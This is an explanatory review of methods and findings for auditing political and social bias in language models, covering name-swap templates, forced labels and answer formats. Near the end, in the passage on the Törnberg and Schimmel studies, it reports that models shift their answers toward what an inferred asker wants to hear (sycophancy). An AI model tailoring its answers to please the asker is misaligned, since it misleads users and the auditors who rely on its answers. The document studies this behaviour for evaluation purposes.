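In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues used the two-stage method with 19 models in late 2024. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of government to activists and writers. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positively it portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. They avoided direct questions because earlier studies had found the answers inconsistent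 and sensitive to wording. They used the six official UN languages, but tested each model only in those it officially supports.

The researchers compared each description with a Wikipedia summary to check that the model knew who the person was. They converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and gave each person tags for political positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They then averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags to build a profile of every model in every language.

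This design largely avoids unequal facts, because every model describes the same people. If one model's descriptions are consistently more positive than another's, the difference must come from how the models select, word or rate the facts, or from facts that some models lack.

Models from Western countries rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights higher than other models did, while models from Arab countries rated them lower. Prompts in Chinese produced higher ratings for people who support China's position and lower ratings for its critics. Models from the same country also differed, with American models, for instance, varying in how they rated people with progressive values.

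The study's title claims more than this evidence supports. The region where a model is built often determines which language dominates its training text, so the differences could come from that text even if the developer never decided to promote a view. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences without knowing how companies built the models.

Each score also depends on both what the model wrote and how it rates text. Suppose model A rates its own description of a politician at 0.8 and model B rates its own at 0.5. If A would rate B's description at 0.7, and B would rate A's at 0.6, then only 0.1 of the 0.3 difference comes from the descriptions. The other 0.2 comes from A giving the same text higher scores than B does. Having the models rate each other's descriptions, or having one outside scorer rate them all, would separate the two effects.

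### Emotional labels for headlines

A label can also describe how an imagined person reacts to something. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, October 2026) reported an experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each model read news headlines and chose one of three labels on each of six scales, such as happy/neutral/unhappy and calm/neutral/angry.

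The researchers ran every prompt six times, once for each possible order of the three options, and kept a label only if at least four runs agreed. This removed many answers that depended on the order. When the prompt marked false headlines as false, for example, Nemotron gave a usable label for confidence on only 369 of 1,000.

The first experiment used 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines, with instructions for the model to imagine that it was capable of emotions. Each headline appeared in two separate conversations, once alone and once marked "confirmed as FALSE" or "confirmed as TRUE". Marking false headlines as false raised the share of positive labels from 15% to 68% and cut negative labels from 57% to 13%. Marking true headlines as true changed little, with negative labels rising from 41% to 44%.

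The change for false headlines makes sense because learning that an alarming story is false is usually a relief. Nemotron was an exception, with 96% of its mood labels still negative after the correction. The prompts that included a verdict also told the model to reflect on its response, so the experiment measures the effect of both together.

The second experiment used 300 headlines of each kind and told the models to pretend to be one of 12 people who differed in race, gender and age, such as a 25-year-old Black man. Four models, six scales and four conditions gave 96 possible comparisons between Black and White personas. Of these, 84 were statistically significant, and the Black persona received the more negative labels in 82.

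For false headlines without a verdict, the median odds ratio was 0.64. At that ratio, if 40% of the labels for White personas were positive, about 30% of the labels for Black personas would be.

Adding the verdict did not remove this disparity. When the models were told that a false headline was false, the gap grew on five of the six scales for GPT-5.4 mini and on three for Nemotron. It narrowed or reversed for Claude, whose labels became almost uniformly positive for everyone.

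AlDahoul and colleagues think the gap more likely comes from a general association between Black personas and negative emotions than from some headlines reasonably troubling a Black reader more. Only 42 of the 600 headlines concerned race, immigration or policing, and the gap was about as large on the others. The researchers also note that some of the largest differences were in anger, which fits an old stereotype.

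These labels describe the persona's feelings, so they don't directly measure sentiment towards Black people. A model could portray Black readers as angrier and still describe them with high regard. The experiment also can't show whether the gap would appear in ordinary writing, because the models could only choose from fixed options.

### A model's own rating and its forecast

A tester can ask for the model's own rating ("How favourable are you towards Korsia?") or for its prediction of public opinion ("What percentage of people have a favourable opinion of Korsia?"). The answers can differ widely. For example, a model could rate Korsia 3 out of 5 while correctly predicting that only 20% of people like it.

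In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) studied language models' forecasts from the 2024 US presidential election, using answers that other researchers had collected almost daily during the campaign. The prompts asked models to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five opinion polls from July to October.

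All nine model versions in the comparison overestimated Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted more than 80%. For Trump, the errors were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Giving models web search did not consistently help.

The comparison is imperfect because the models were predicting an exit poll of voters, while some of the polls covered all adults. But this difference is unlikely to explain errors of 30 points or more. Refusals may also have affected the results. For example, Claude 3 Haiku made predictions for Trump but refused to make them for Harris, so the researchers could include only its predictions for Trump.

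Parikh and colleagues warn against reading the Harris result as a sign that the models liked her, because the prompt asked about voters' opinions, not the models' own. They suggest that the models may have learned from text that over-represents some parts of the electorate, and that there was less text about Harris, who entered the race late. The researchers could tell that the forecasts were wrong because a forecast, unlike a model's own rating, can be checked against a poll.

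Some surveys mix sentiment with prediction. Three of the FavScore questions ask the model to predict whether conditions in a country will improve over the next twelve months. Chang and colleagues' instruction to answer as "a political respondent" could lead a model to guess what a typical respondent would say. A high rating for Zelenskyy might then be a forecast of public opinion stated as the model's own view.

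A tester could check for this by asking the model both to rate each target and to predict the public's opinion of it. If a model rates Korsia well below Veldania but predicts that the public likes them equally, its rating is not just a guess about public opinion.

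## What changes when only the name in a sentence changes?

Some sentences have the same correct label whatever name they contain, such as the earlier one about a country whose funding claims collapse. In a name-swap test, a model labels such a sentence repeatedly, often hundreds of times, with only the name changed each time, so a change in the label indicates that the name affected it.

Unlike in Huang and colleagues' procedure, the model itself does the judging, so the errors of an outside scorer can't create a difference.

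### 1,319 politicians in the same 450 sentences

A sentence saying that a politician "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" is favourable whoever the politician is. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) give this example in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They took 450 sentences from European news reports, 150 each positive, neutral and negative towards a politician, and put each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence. Seven models labelled the sentiment towards the named politician in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, producing 593,550 labels per model in each language and nearly 25 million in all. The models included GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen, all now superseded.

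The researchers wrote a male and a female version of each sentence so that the pronouns would match the name. They rejected sentences that could only be about one person, such as a report on Angela Merkel's coalition talks with Germany's Social Democrats. But they accepted some odd ones, including a sentence in which somebody recommends that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties", which becomes absurd when Jacinda Ardern, a recent prime minister of New Zealand, replaces Mussolini.

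To measure how much the labels vary, they used entropy, which is 0 when every name gets the same label and rises as the labels spread out. (Semantic entropy applies the same formula to groups of answers that mean the same thing.) If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of names that get each label, the entropy for that sentence is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃)

Suppose a model labels a critical sentence negative for 80% of the names, neutral for 10% and positive for 10%. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.92 bits. The maximum for three labels is 1.58 bits, when each label goes to a third of the names. A model's inconsistency in one language is the average over all *m* sentences:

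IC = (1/*m*) × the sum of *H* over every sentence

All 42 combinations of model and language showed some inconsistency, measured by entropy. But a model that labelled everything neutral would get the best possible entropy score, 0, with two-thirds of its labels wrong, so the researchers also reported accuracy. Entropy also doesn't show how strongly a model prefers one label over another. If a model is nearly undecided between neutral and negative, even a very small effect from a name can change the label.

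Entropy also does not show which names get more positive labels, so the researchers compared average sentiment across political positions. Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre generally got more positive labels, and those of the right and far right more negative ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and larger in the big versions of Llama 3 and Qwen than in the small ones. There were exceptions, such as the smaller Llama 3, which showed no significant penalty for the far right in Arabic. The significance test results printed for GPT-4o-mini are identical in Chinese and English, so one set is presumably a copying error.

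Average scores for individuals ranged from +0.14 for Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought the Mafia, to −0.81 for Adolf Hitler, on a scale from −1 to 1. Correct labels would average 0 for everyone, because the test has equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. Hitler's score means that the models labeled most sentences about him negative, including many that praise him. The test counts negative labels on praise as errors, though human readers might also suspect sarcasm in a sentence that praises Hitler.

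The sentiment of the sentences was also less clear than the test assumes. In preliminary trials on four of the models, with the original names in place, F1 scores for the chosen prompt ranged from 0.53 to 0.74. News writing can be subtle, and the name has more influence when a sentence is ambiguous.

The prompt may have added to the effect, because one of its nine labeled examples marks a sentence about Marine Le Pen, a leader of the French far right, as negative. This may have lowered her score (−0.28), and perhaps those of politicians like her. The same group's later audit replaced the names in its examples with X and still found low scores for Le Pen and the far right, so the example can't be the whole explanation.

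### Swapping in names that belong to nobody

A model could react to a politician's reputation or only to the sound of the name. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-4 invent a counterpart for every politician, with the same gender, birth year and country. With these fictional names, most of the political pattern disappeared. Inconsistency fell, accuracy usually rose slightly, and the most extreme scores were only +0.036 (Talita Ribeiro) and −0.057 (János Sárközi).

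So most of the bias depended on what the models had learned about real people. The remaining bias followed gender and nationality. Female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower, with several Vladimirs near the bottom of the list. These differences can look like a small political bias because women in this sample are more common on the left and 90% of its far-right politicians are men.

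*Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary by CEA-List, the institute where the researchers work, reports that the replacement also cuts the bias in half without hurting performance. The later audit replaced each name with X, which removes any difference between names because the input is the same for everybody. Accuracy did not change significantly. That is encouraging for software that labels single sentences, but the test sentences contained no other clues to who X was. A full news article usually contains such clues, and it may also need the names to make sense.

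### From labels to probabilities

In their 2026 audit, Elbouanani and colleagues extended the test to 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. They ran 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in English, Russian and Chinese. Each kind of target had one sentiment task and three tasks that resembled professional uses, such as judging a country's credibility or a company's financial risk. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each of the 12 tasks, with X in place of the name, and the researchers put every name into every sentence for its kind of target. That gives 9,927,000 combinations of name and sentence, or 1.9 billion data points across the 16 models, three languages and four versions of the prompt.

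GPT-5.1 had to include several random keywords in each sentence, imply the intended label without stating it, and avoid anything that pointed to a real place or event. In one sentence for the sentiment task, observers describe recent diplomatic engagements with X as strained and increasingly confrontational.

The researchers scored each sentence from the probabilities of the permitted labels. Write *e* for the name, *t* for the sentence template and *w*ₗ for a number that says how favourable label *l* is. The expected score is

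*s*(*e*, *t*) = the sum over all labels *l* of *w*ₗ × P(*l* | *t*, *e*)

Suppose a model gives a sentence about Korsia probabilities of 0.2 for "positive", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.3 for "negative". With weights of 1, 0 and −1, the sentence's score is again −0.1.

That number depends mostly on the sentence, so the next step compares Korsia with every other country in the same sentence. If μₜ is the average score over all the countries and σₜ is the standard deviation, the normalised score is

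δ(*e*, *t*) = (*s*(*e*, *t*) − μₜ) / σₜ

With an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, Korsia's normalised score is (−0.1 − 0.05) / 0.1 = −1.5. The audit actually used sentiment weights of 3, 2 and 1, which change the expected score to 1.9 and the average to 2.05 but leave the normalised score at −1.5.

Two rounds of averaging follow. A country's score for task *T*, which has *n* templates, is

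Δ(*e*, *T*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of δ(*e*, *t*) over the *n* templates

and its overall score, Δ(*e*), is the average of its task scores. If Korsia scored −1.5, 0.3 and −0.6 in the only three sentences of a task, its score for the task would be −0.6.

Normalising makes the scores relative, so the average country always gets 0, and a positive score shows only that a country did better than the average for the list. It also discards the size of the original difference. If a model shifts Korsia's expected score by 0.2 and the standard deviation across countries is 0.2, Korsia gets a score of 1. Korsia also gets 1 if another model shifts it by 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.002, although that model hardly distinguishes between countries. A large average therefore shows that a model places a name consistently above or below the others from sentence to sentence, but not that the name changes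 many answers.

### Politicians, countries and companies

The table below shows the main differences between groups. The effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and 0.8 or more is conventionally considered large. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the scores are bell-shaped and have the same spread in each group.

| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Average scores | Effect size | Chance that a random member of the first group scores higher |
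|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, centre-left and centrist politicians | Right and far-right politicians | 0.040 and −0.052 | 0.96 | 75% |
| Female politicians | Male politicians | 0.075 and −0.019 | 0.99 | 76% |
| Western industrialised countries | Global South | 0.277 and −0.053 | 1.94 | 91% |
| Western companies | Global South companies | 0.045 and −0.023 | 0.60 | 66% |

Gender explains little of the political gap. Women make up about 23% of the higher-scoring political group and 13% of the lower-scoring one. The gap between women and men is 0.094, so that imbalance would produce a difference of only about 0.01, compared with the 0.092 that the audit found.

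The pattern also varied by task. Far-right politicians scored well below the rest when the models had to say whether a policy served the public, populism or lobbyists (−0.131 versus 0.017), but slightly above the rest on leadership. The ten highest-scoring politicians on leadership were all women.

Famous politicians had the most extreme overall scores, with Ardern at +0.55 and Donald Trump at −0.87. For obscure politicians, the models seem to have relied on the name itself. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the pairs of politicians the models treated most alike almost all had the same or similar first names, such as Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz. An average over 984 politicians therefore mixes reputation with the associations of a first name.

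Among countries, Sweden (+0.62), Denmark (+0.60) and Norway (+0.58) scored highest, and North Korea (−1.26), the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and Syria (−0.91) scored lowest. The richest countries scored above average in every task, and the poorest scored below average. The gap was widest in a task about humanitarian emergencies.

Whether these gaps are errors depends on whether the model is asked to judge only what the sentence says or the real situation it describes. In the humanitarian task, models had to grade the urgency of a situation on four levels. One sentence describes weeks of blocked aid, mass displacement and rapidly worsening conditions in areas that X governs. A human analyst might well consider this more urgent in Syria than in Sweden, which has more resources to cope. The models' answers matched the intended labels poorly, with an average F1 of 0.451, so the sentences left plenty of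 room for background knowledge to affect the answers.

The sentiment task is cleaner because the model only has to judge what the sentence expresses. It produced the smallest differences between countries, most of them near 0, with a few outliers such as Russia and Myanmar. Much of the overall gap between rich and poor countries must therefore come from the other tasks, which prompt the model to judge as an expert would.

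The credibility task is the most troubling of these. It has only two labels, and the average F1 was 0.868, so the sentence usually determined the label. Western countries were still rated more credible than countries in the Global South. For North Korea, the F1 was 0.16 below the average, so its name caused mistakes.

Such mistakes were rare, however, and most names had F1 scores close to the average. Across all the tasks, the drop in F1 was 0.10 for North Korea, 0.04 for Ethiopia's state defence manufacturer and 0.03 for Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Navalny's name had a strongly positive score (+0.50). A bonus can cause as many errors as a penalty, because it makes the model mislabel criticism, just as a penalty makes it mislabel praise.

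### Why one score per country can mislead

Israel averaged +0.149 on credibility, humanitarian emergencies and sentiment, but −0.427 on international law. Every sentence in the legal task described a violation, and the model chose between "ordinary breach" and "serious violation". The models were therefore more likely than average to call the same violation serious when the sentence named Israel. Averaging the four tasks gives about 0.005, which would make the models look neutral toward Israel.

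The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom also did badly on the legal task, while Ukraine and Taiwan did well. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the models associate prominence and military activity with breaking the law. A general preference for the West can't explain that pattern, since two of the four countries that did badly are Western.

Companies showed similar reversals. Financial firms scored +0.103 on the quality of their products and −0.139 on regulatory violations, while agricultural firms scored −0.079 and +0.101 respectively. European companies had a reputation for quality, but the models also labelled their violations more severely than those of African companies. One possible reason is that regulators and journalists write more about large European firms, so those names appear in training data alongside both good reviews and fines.

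The highest-scoring companies were Google (+0.82) and Microsoft (+0.69), and the lowest was PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company (−0.59). TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, also scored poorly (−0.28). A record like TEPCO's is a fair reason to worry about the company, but it doesn't justify reading a favourable sentence about its latest earnings as a bad sign.

### Scale, instruction tuning and language

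To compare models, the researchers averaged the absolute values of the scores, which measures the typical size of the bias regardless of direction. Larger models showed more bias than smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076), and English prompts produced more than Russian or Chinese prompts (0.203 against 0.088 and 0.085). Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average from 0.074 to 0.092, and using numbers instead of words as labels raised it from 0.076 to 0.088. None of these changes reversed the overall direction of the biases.

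English, worked examples and numerical labels also made the models more accurate, and the two effects may be related. A model that understands the task better makes fewer random errors, so any effect a name has will be more consistent from sentence to sentence, which raises the normalised averages. Larger models' biases may therefore be more consistent without being stronger. Comparing the raw expected scores would show whether they are stronger.

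Instruction tuning probably reduces this bias in some models, but the amount is unknown. Elbouanani and colleagues report that the base versions of two Qwen3 models deviated more from neutral than the tuned versions. However, the latest version of their paper gives the same drop, from 0.432 to 0.346, for both the size of the bias and the variation between languages. The figures probably belong to the variation between languages, since every other figure for the size of the bias lies between 0.07 and 0.22. One sentence in the paper also describes the bias in base models as weaker, which contradicts the reported reduction.

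A similar problem affects the claim that models are no more positive about a country in its own language. The Russian results support the claim, with an average for Russian targets of 0.001 in English and −0.031 in Russian. For Chinese targets, the researchers write that scores were lower in Chinese but give the figures as "0.021 vs -0.054", which, in the order of their sentence, makes the Chinese score higher. Their maps show lower scores for China in Chinese, so they may have swapped the two numbers. Until they correct the figures, the Russian result is more reliable.

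Normalising also affects comparisons between languages. If a model rates every country more warmly in Chinese than in English, the average rises too and the normalised scores stay the same. The audit can show whether China gains or loses relative to other countries, but not whether the model's tone changes overall.

### Do generated sentences behave like real ones?

GPT-5.1 wrote the test sentences, so the results could reflect its style more than ordinary text. To check, Elbouanani and colleagues took collections of real sentences about politicians, political parties, companies and news sources, and masked the names. They had GPT-5.1 write a matching set for each collection and computed bias scores from both. Across seven models and three languages, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and most were above 0.8.

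This is good evidence that tests with generated sentences and tests with real ones show models favoring much the same politicians and companies. The check is less complete than it looks, because GPT-5.1 also rewrote real sentences that contained details that could reveal the target. None of the collections concerned countries, so the audit's largest gaps, which were between countries, were not checked against real text. The check covered only sentiment, stance and fact-checking, so the results for legal breaches and humanitarian emergencies were not checked either.

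The inputs were single sentences, either real or generated, and the outputs were labels from a fixed list, so the audit doesn't cover free writing. The 16 models date from December 2023 to April 2025, and the researchers left out closed systems such as GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The 2025 study included one closed model, GPT-4o-mini.

### What templates can distort

Small changes to a template can greatly change the measured bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote the templates from earlier bias tests by hand without changing their meaning. Measured bias fell by as much as 81% when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and rose by as much as 162% when the task was to fill in a missing word.

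The audit averaged scores across 1,000 templates per task, which should cancel out most quirks in the wording of individual templates, but not patterns that GPT-5.1 repeats throughout the set. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores remain sensitive to phrasing.

A different problem arises when a template states something that writers normally leave out. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained models from three older families to classify sentiment, then gave them sentences such as "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage" with different ethnic groups in the blank. For each group, they measured how often a model mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative, then subtracted the average over all the groups. If the error rate were 12% for one group and 8% on average, that group's gap would be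 4 percentage points.

For most models, the sentences about white people had an error rate significantly above the average. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against white people. They suspect, as DeepMind did with Gopher, that the models handle these sentences badly because writers rarely mention that somebody is white. This hypothesis fits the finding that these sentences often had error rates similar to those for sentences about African Americans.

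This problem affects the names of countries and politicians less because writers can't easily leave them out. Changing the name can still produce an unusual combination. For example, very little text describes mass displacement in areas that Sweden governs, so a model's probabilities for a sentence describing this may partly reflect how unusual the sentence is.

Another weakness of templates is that once they are public, a developer could train a model to behave well on exactly those words. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checks for this in two closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which rated 500 locations on traits such as their inhabitants' intelligence. The researchers reworded the instructions and the topics, shortened the scale, and reversed it so that 0 meant the most intelligent. Neither model looked less biased under the original wording than under the altered versions, so there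 was no sign that either had been trained on the original.

GPT-6 Luna rated nearly every place close to 5 out of 9.9, but places with higher infant mortality tended to get slightly lower ratings for intelligence in every version except one. That version reversed the scale and used place names, and its correlation was −0.01, so a tester who used only that version would have found no pattern. The differences were tiny, with a typical spread of at most 0.14 points in every version that kept the long scale. Normalising them as the audit does would hide how small they are.

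## Do forced labels reveal an attitude or create one?

Testers often force a label because it gets past evasive answers and lets them compare targets exactly. In *Too Open for Opinion*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that used language models to simulate people's opinions and behaviour, and found that only 11 included any free text.

The objection to forced labels is that a model with no preference still has to pick one. Its answer may then depend on the order of the options or on a tiny difference in their probabilities, and the tester could mistake that answer for an attitude.

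### From indifference to 70% positive

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 times for its sentiment towards Korsia and gets 900 neutral answers, 70 positive and 30 negative. The tester then uses constrained decoding to rule out "neutral". The software splits the probability of "neutral" between the other two labels in proportion to their original probabilities, so the answers become 70% positive and 30% negative. At temperature 0, they would all be positive.

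Forcing also magnifies differences between targets. If the same model's answers about Veldania are 90% neutral, 3% positive and 7% negative, the positive rates for the two countries differ by 4 percentage points before forcing and by 40 afterwards.

A tester could also get the 70% figure by asking 100 times and discarding the neutral answers, but the figure would then depend on only ten answers, seven positive and three negative. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Rewriting the question without a neutral option creates a new prompt, so the model may not keep the same ratio of positive to negative answers.

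Which figure matters depends on the application. Software that must pass or refuse every loan report forces the model to choose, so forced labels show how the model will treat Korsian borrowers, even if its preference is weak. A chatbot's users usually let it answer "it depends", so the 90% share of neutral answers is more informative for them.

### When models may decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict. The models could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended. The share of answers that chose either of these options, called the neutrality rate, ranged from 48.2% to 100% across the models. These were abstract values, though, and the rates for countries or social groups could be quite different.

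The researchers then compared these stated preferences with revealed preferences, meaning what the models chose in concrete situations. They used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system, such as one monitoring a clinical trial, must take one of two actions that support different values. For each model, they ranked 16 values by its direct answers and again by its choices in the dilemmas, leaving out neutral answers. They then correlated the two rankings:

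| Direct question | Dilemma | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row supports the case against forced labels. When the models had to answer every direct question, their weak preferences added noise to the ranking. Letting them stay neutral removed much of that noise.

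But the dilemmas in the second row were still forced, and the models' choices agreed fairly well with the preferences they had volunteered, so forced answers can contain real information. A correlation near zero in the third row doesn't show that a model's statements and choices conflict, because some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma and left too few choices to rank 16 values reliably.

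Mahajan and colleagues also instructed each model to follow its own stated ranking in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. Even a model's unforced statements of preference may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

Neutrality was much rarer in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026), which asked models about disputes that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power stations. The models answered on a five-point scale between two opposing positions and seldom chose the neutral midpoint, possibly because it meant indifference and there was no option for "it depends". A neutrality rate therefore reflects which neutral answers are offered as well as the model's preferences.

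Nikolaev found that the models were often incoherent, but that different models agreed remarkably often on the issues where they took a side. Models picking at random would not agree this often, so at least some of their answers reflect something they learned.

### Option order and agreement

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models favoured whichever option came last. Suppose a model prefers Korsia to Veldania 45% of the time when Korsia comes first and 65% when it comes last. The average, 55%, is the better estimate of its preference. A tester who always put Korsia last would report 65%, overstating the preference by about 10 points.

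The average still doesn't distinguish a model that always picks the last option from one that picks at random, because both choose Korsia 50% of the time across the two orders. The tester should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

The letters that label the options can matter more than their positions. In another experiment described by Didenko and colleagues, an older Llama model answered 1,000 questions balanced across the letters A to D and chose A 34.6% of the time but D only 15.8%. Telling models that the options were in random order did not remove such biases. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study in which models' survey answers became close to random after the researchers corrected for order and labels. This is the strongest evidence here that a forced label can be an artefact, although it comes from older models.

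Some newer models have similar problems. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they refused too often, gave unstable answers or changed their answers when the options were reordered. This is reasonable, but it means the results describe only models that answer survey questions fairly consistently.

A model may also tend to agree with any statement it reads. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, show how this could distort the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire with 62 statements. By their count, agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 statements and the left-wing answer to 20, while the other six have no political direction. "Agree" moves the score one point in the direction of the statement, so someone who agreed with everything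 would average

(36 − 20) / 62 = 0.26

points to the right, on a scale from −2 to 2. The six models they tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42, which is to the left. A habit of agreeing can't explain that result and may even have made the models look less left-wing than they otherwise would.

A tester can detect a habit of agreeing by asking how strongly a model agrees that Korsia is trustworthy and, in a separate conversation, that Korsia is untrustworthy. If the model agrees with both, neither answer is good evidence of its sentiment.

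### Answers that make a good impression

People who fill in questionnaires often choose the answer that makes them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how strongly models can do this. They had nine models play 50 invented people with known personality profiles. Each model completed a personality questionnaire twice as each person, once answering honestly and once trying to make the best possible impression.

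When the models rated one statement at a time, the second instruction shifted their scores strongly towards desirable traits. The shift was much smaller when they had to choose the more accurate of two equally flattering statements. Their choices still matched the assigned profiles fairly well.

So requiring a comparison can make answers more informative. The models could still answer neutrally, since they compared each pair on a seven-point scale with a midpoint. Because the researchers asked the models to exaggerate, the experiment doesn't show how much models improve their answers without being told to.

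A test of sentiment can't copy the method unchanged. If a model must say whether Korsians are more generous or more inventive, both answers are compliments, so the choice doesn't show how favourable the model is towards Korsians. A tester could instead ask which of two countries better deserves a particular compliment. Both answers would be equally polite, and the tester could still compare how the model treats the two countries.

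### Guessing who is asking

A model's idea of a desirable answer may depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 500 questions from US opinion surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and varied only the introduction:

| Introduction | Share of questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers |
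|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view..." | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view..." | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by Wasserstein distance. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since a share that starts at 77% can rise by only 23 percentage points.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models default to a left-leaning asker when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer the asker would want to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time with no introduction, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

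The experiment clearly shows that the answers depend on the asker, so an audit with a single prompt can't establish a fixed political attitude. The evidence is weaker that a guess about the asker causes the usual left-wing lean, because a model that leans left for some other reason might give its own answer when asked what somebody else wants to hear.

Another of their checks also suggests that the guess explains only part of the lean. On the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers right only about 7% as far as introducing the asker as a conservative Republican did. If the lean came mainly from a guess that the asker was a left-leaning academic, the first two introductions should have removed more of it.

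The models may also have taken the conservative introduction partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed but doubt that it explains the whole shift. Either way, a model's rating of Korsia could change if the user mentions being Korsian, so a tester should try prompts from several kinds of users.

### The same questions with and without fixed answers

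If forced labels created attitudes from nothing, they would often contradict what the same model writes freely. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text answers in a study of political stance. For the seven open-weight models, the two had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. Language models rated the free-text answers, and in a check of 200 answers their combined rating fell on the same side as the human rating 80.5% of the time. The two formats may therefore agree more often than the measured 70.6%.

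Loaded words had a larger effect on multiple-choice answers than on free-text answers. Replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" reversed the side the open-weight models took in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. The free-text figure is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model did the rating. For three closed models, the reversal rates were 7.3% for multiple choice and 1.2% for free text.

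Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found sharper contradictions in three small models. They asked each of 360 questions from a test of gender stereotypes in three formats: multiple choice, a statement to rate and an open question. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three with multiple choice and the least biased with open questions.

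That doesn't necessarily make the open answers better. In one example, a girl finds her maths class too easy, while a boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard for him. Asked who is bad at maths, Mistral 7B correctly chose the boy when given fixed options, but in free text it answered that the text did not directly show this. All three models avoided a definite answer more often in free text, and a model that avoids answering shows little bias, whatever it would have chosen.

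Ratings also hid bias when averaged. When a question did not contain enough information to answer it, the models often gave strong ratings in both directions instead of using the midpoint. Such ratings can average out to neutral, just as an average sentiment score can hide a mix of very positive and very negative text.

Other studies found that the format mattered less. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 situations and choose one of three ways to handle their emotions. It then replaced the choice with a rating from 1 to 5 for each option. The links between personality and behaviour stayed largely the same. In both versions, for example, more conscientious characters were less likely to show their real feelings.

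*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared two numeric answer formats for models playing survey respondents. Limiting the answers to multiples of ten made them cluster around a few values, while allowing any number from 0 to 100 spread them more smoothly. The average was too low in both formats.

These two studies switched from one restricted format to another, which may be why their results were more consistent. Moving from fixed answers to free text is a larger change, and the evidence on it is mixed. Didenko and colleagues cite one study that found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open questions, and another that found a median correlation of only 0.04 between a values questionnaire and free-text responses to situations, across 14 comparisons.

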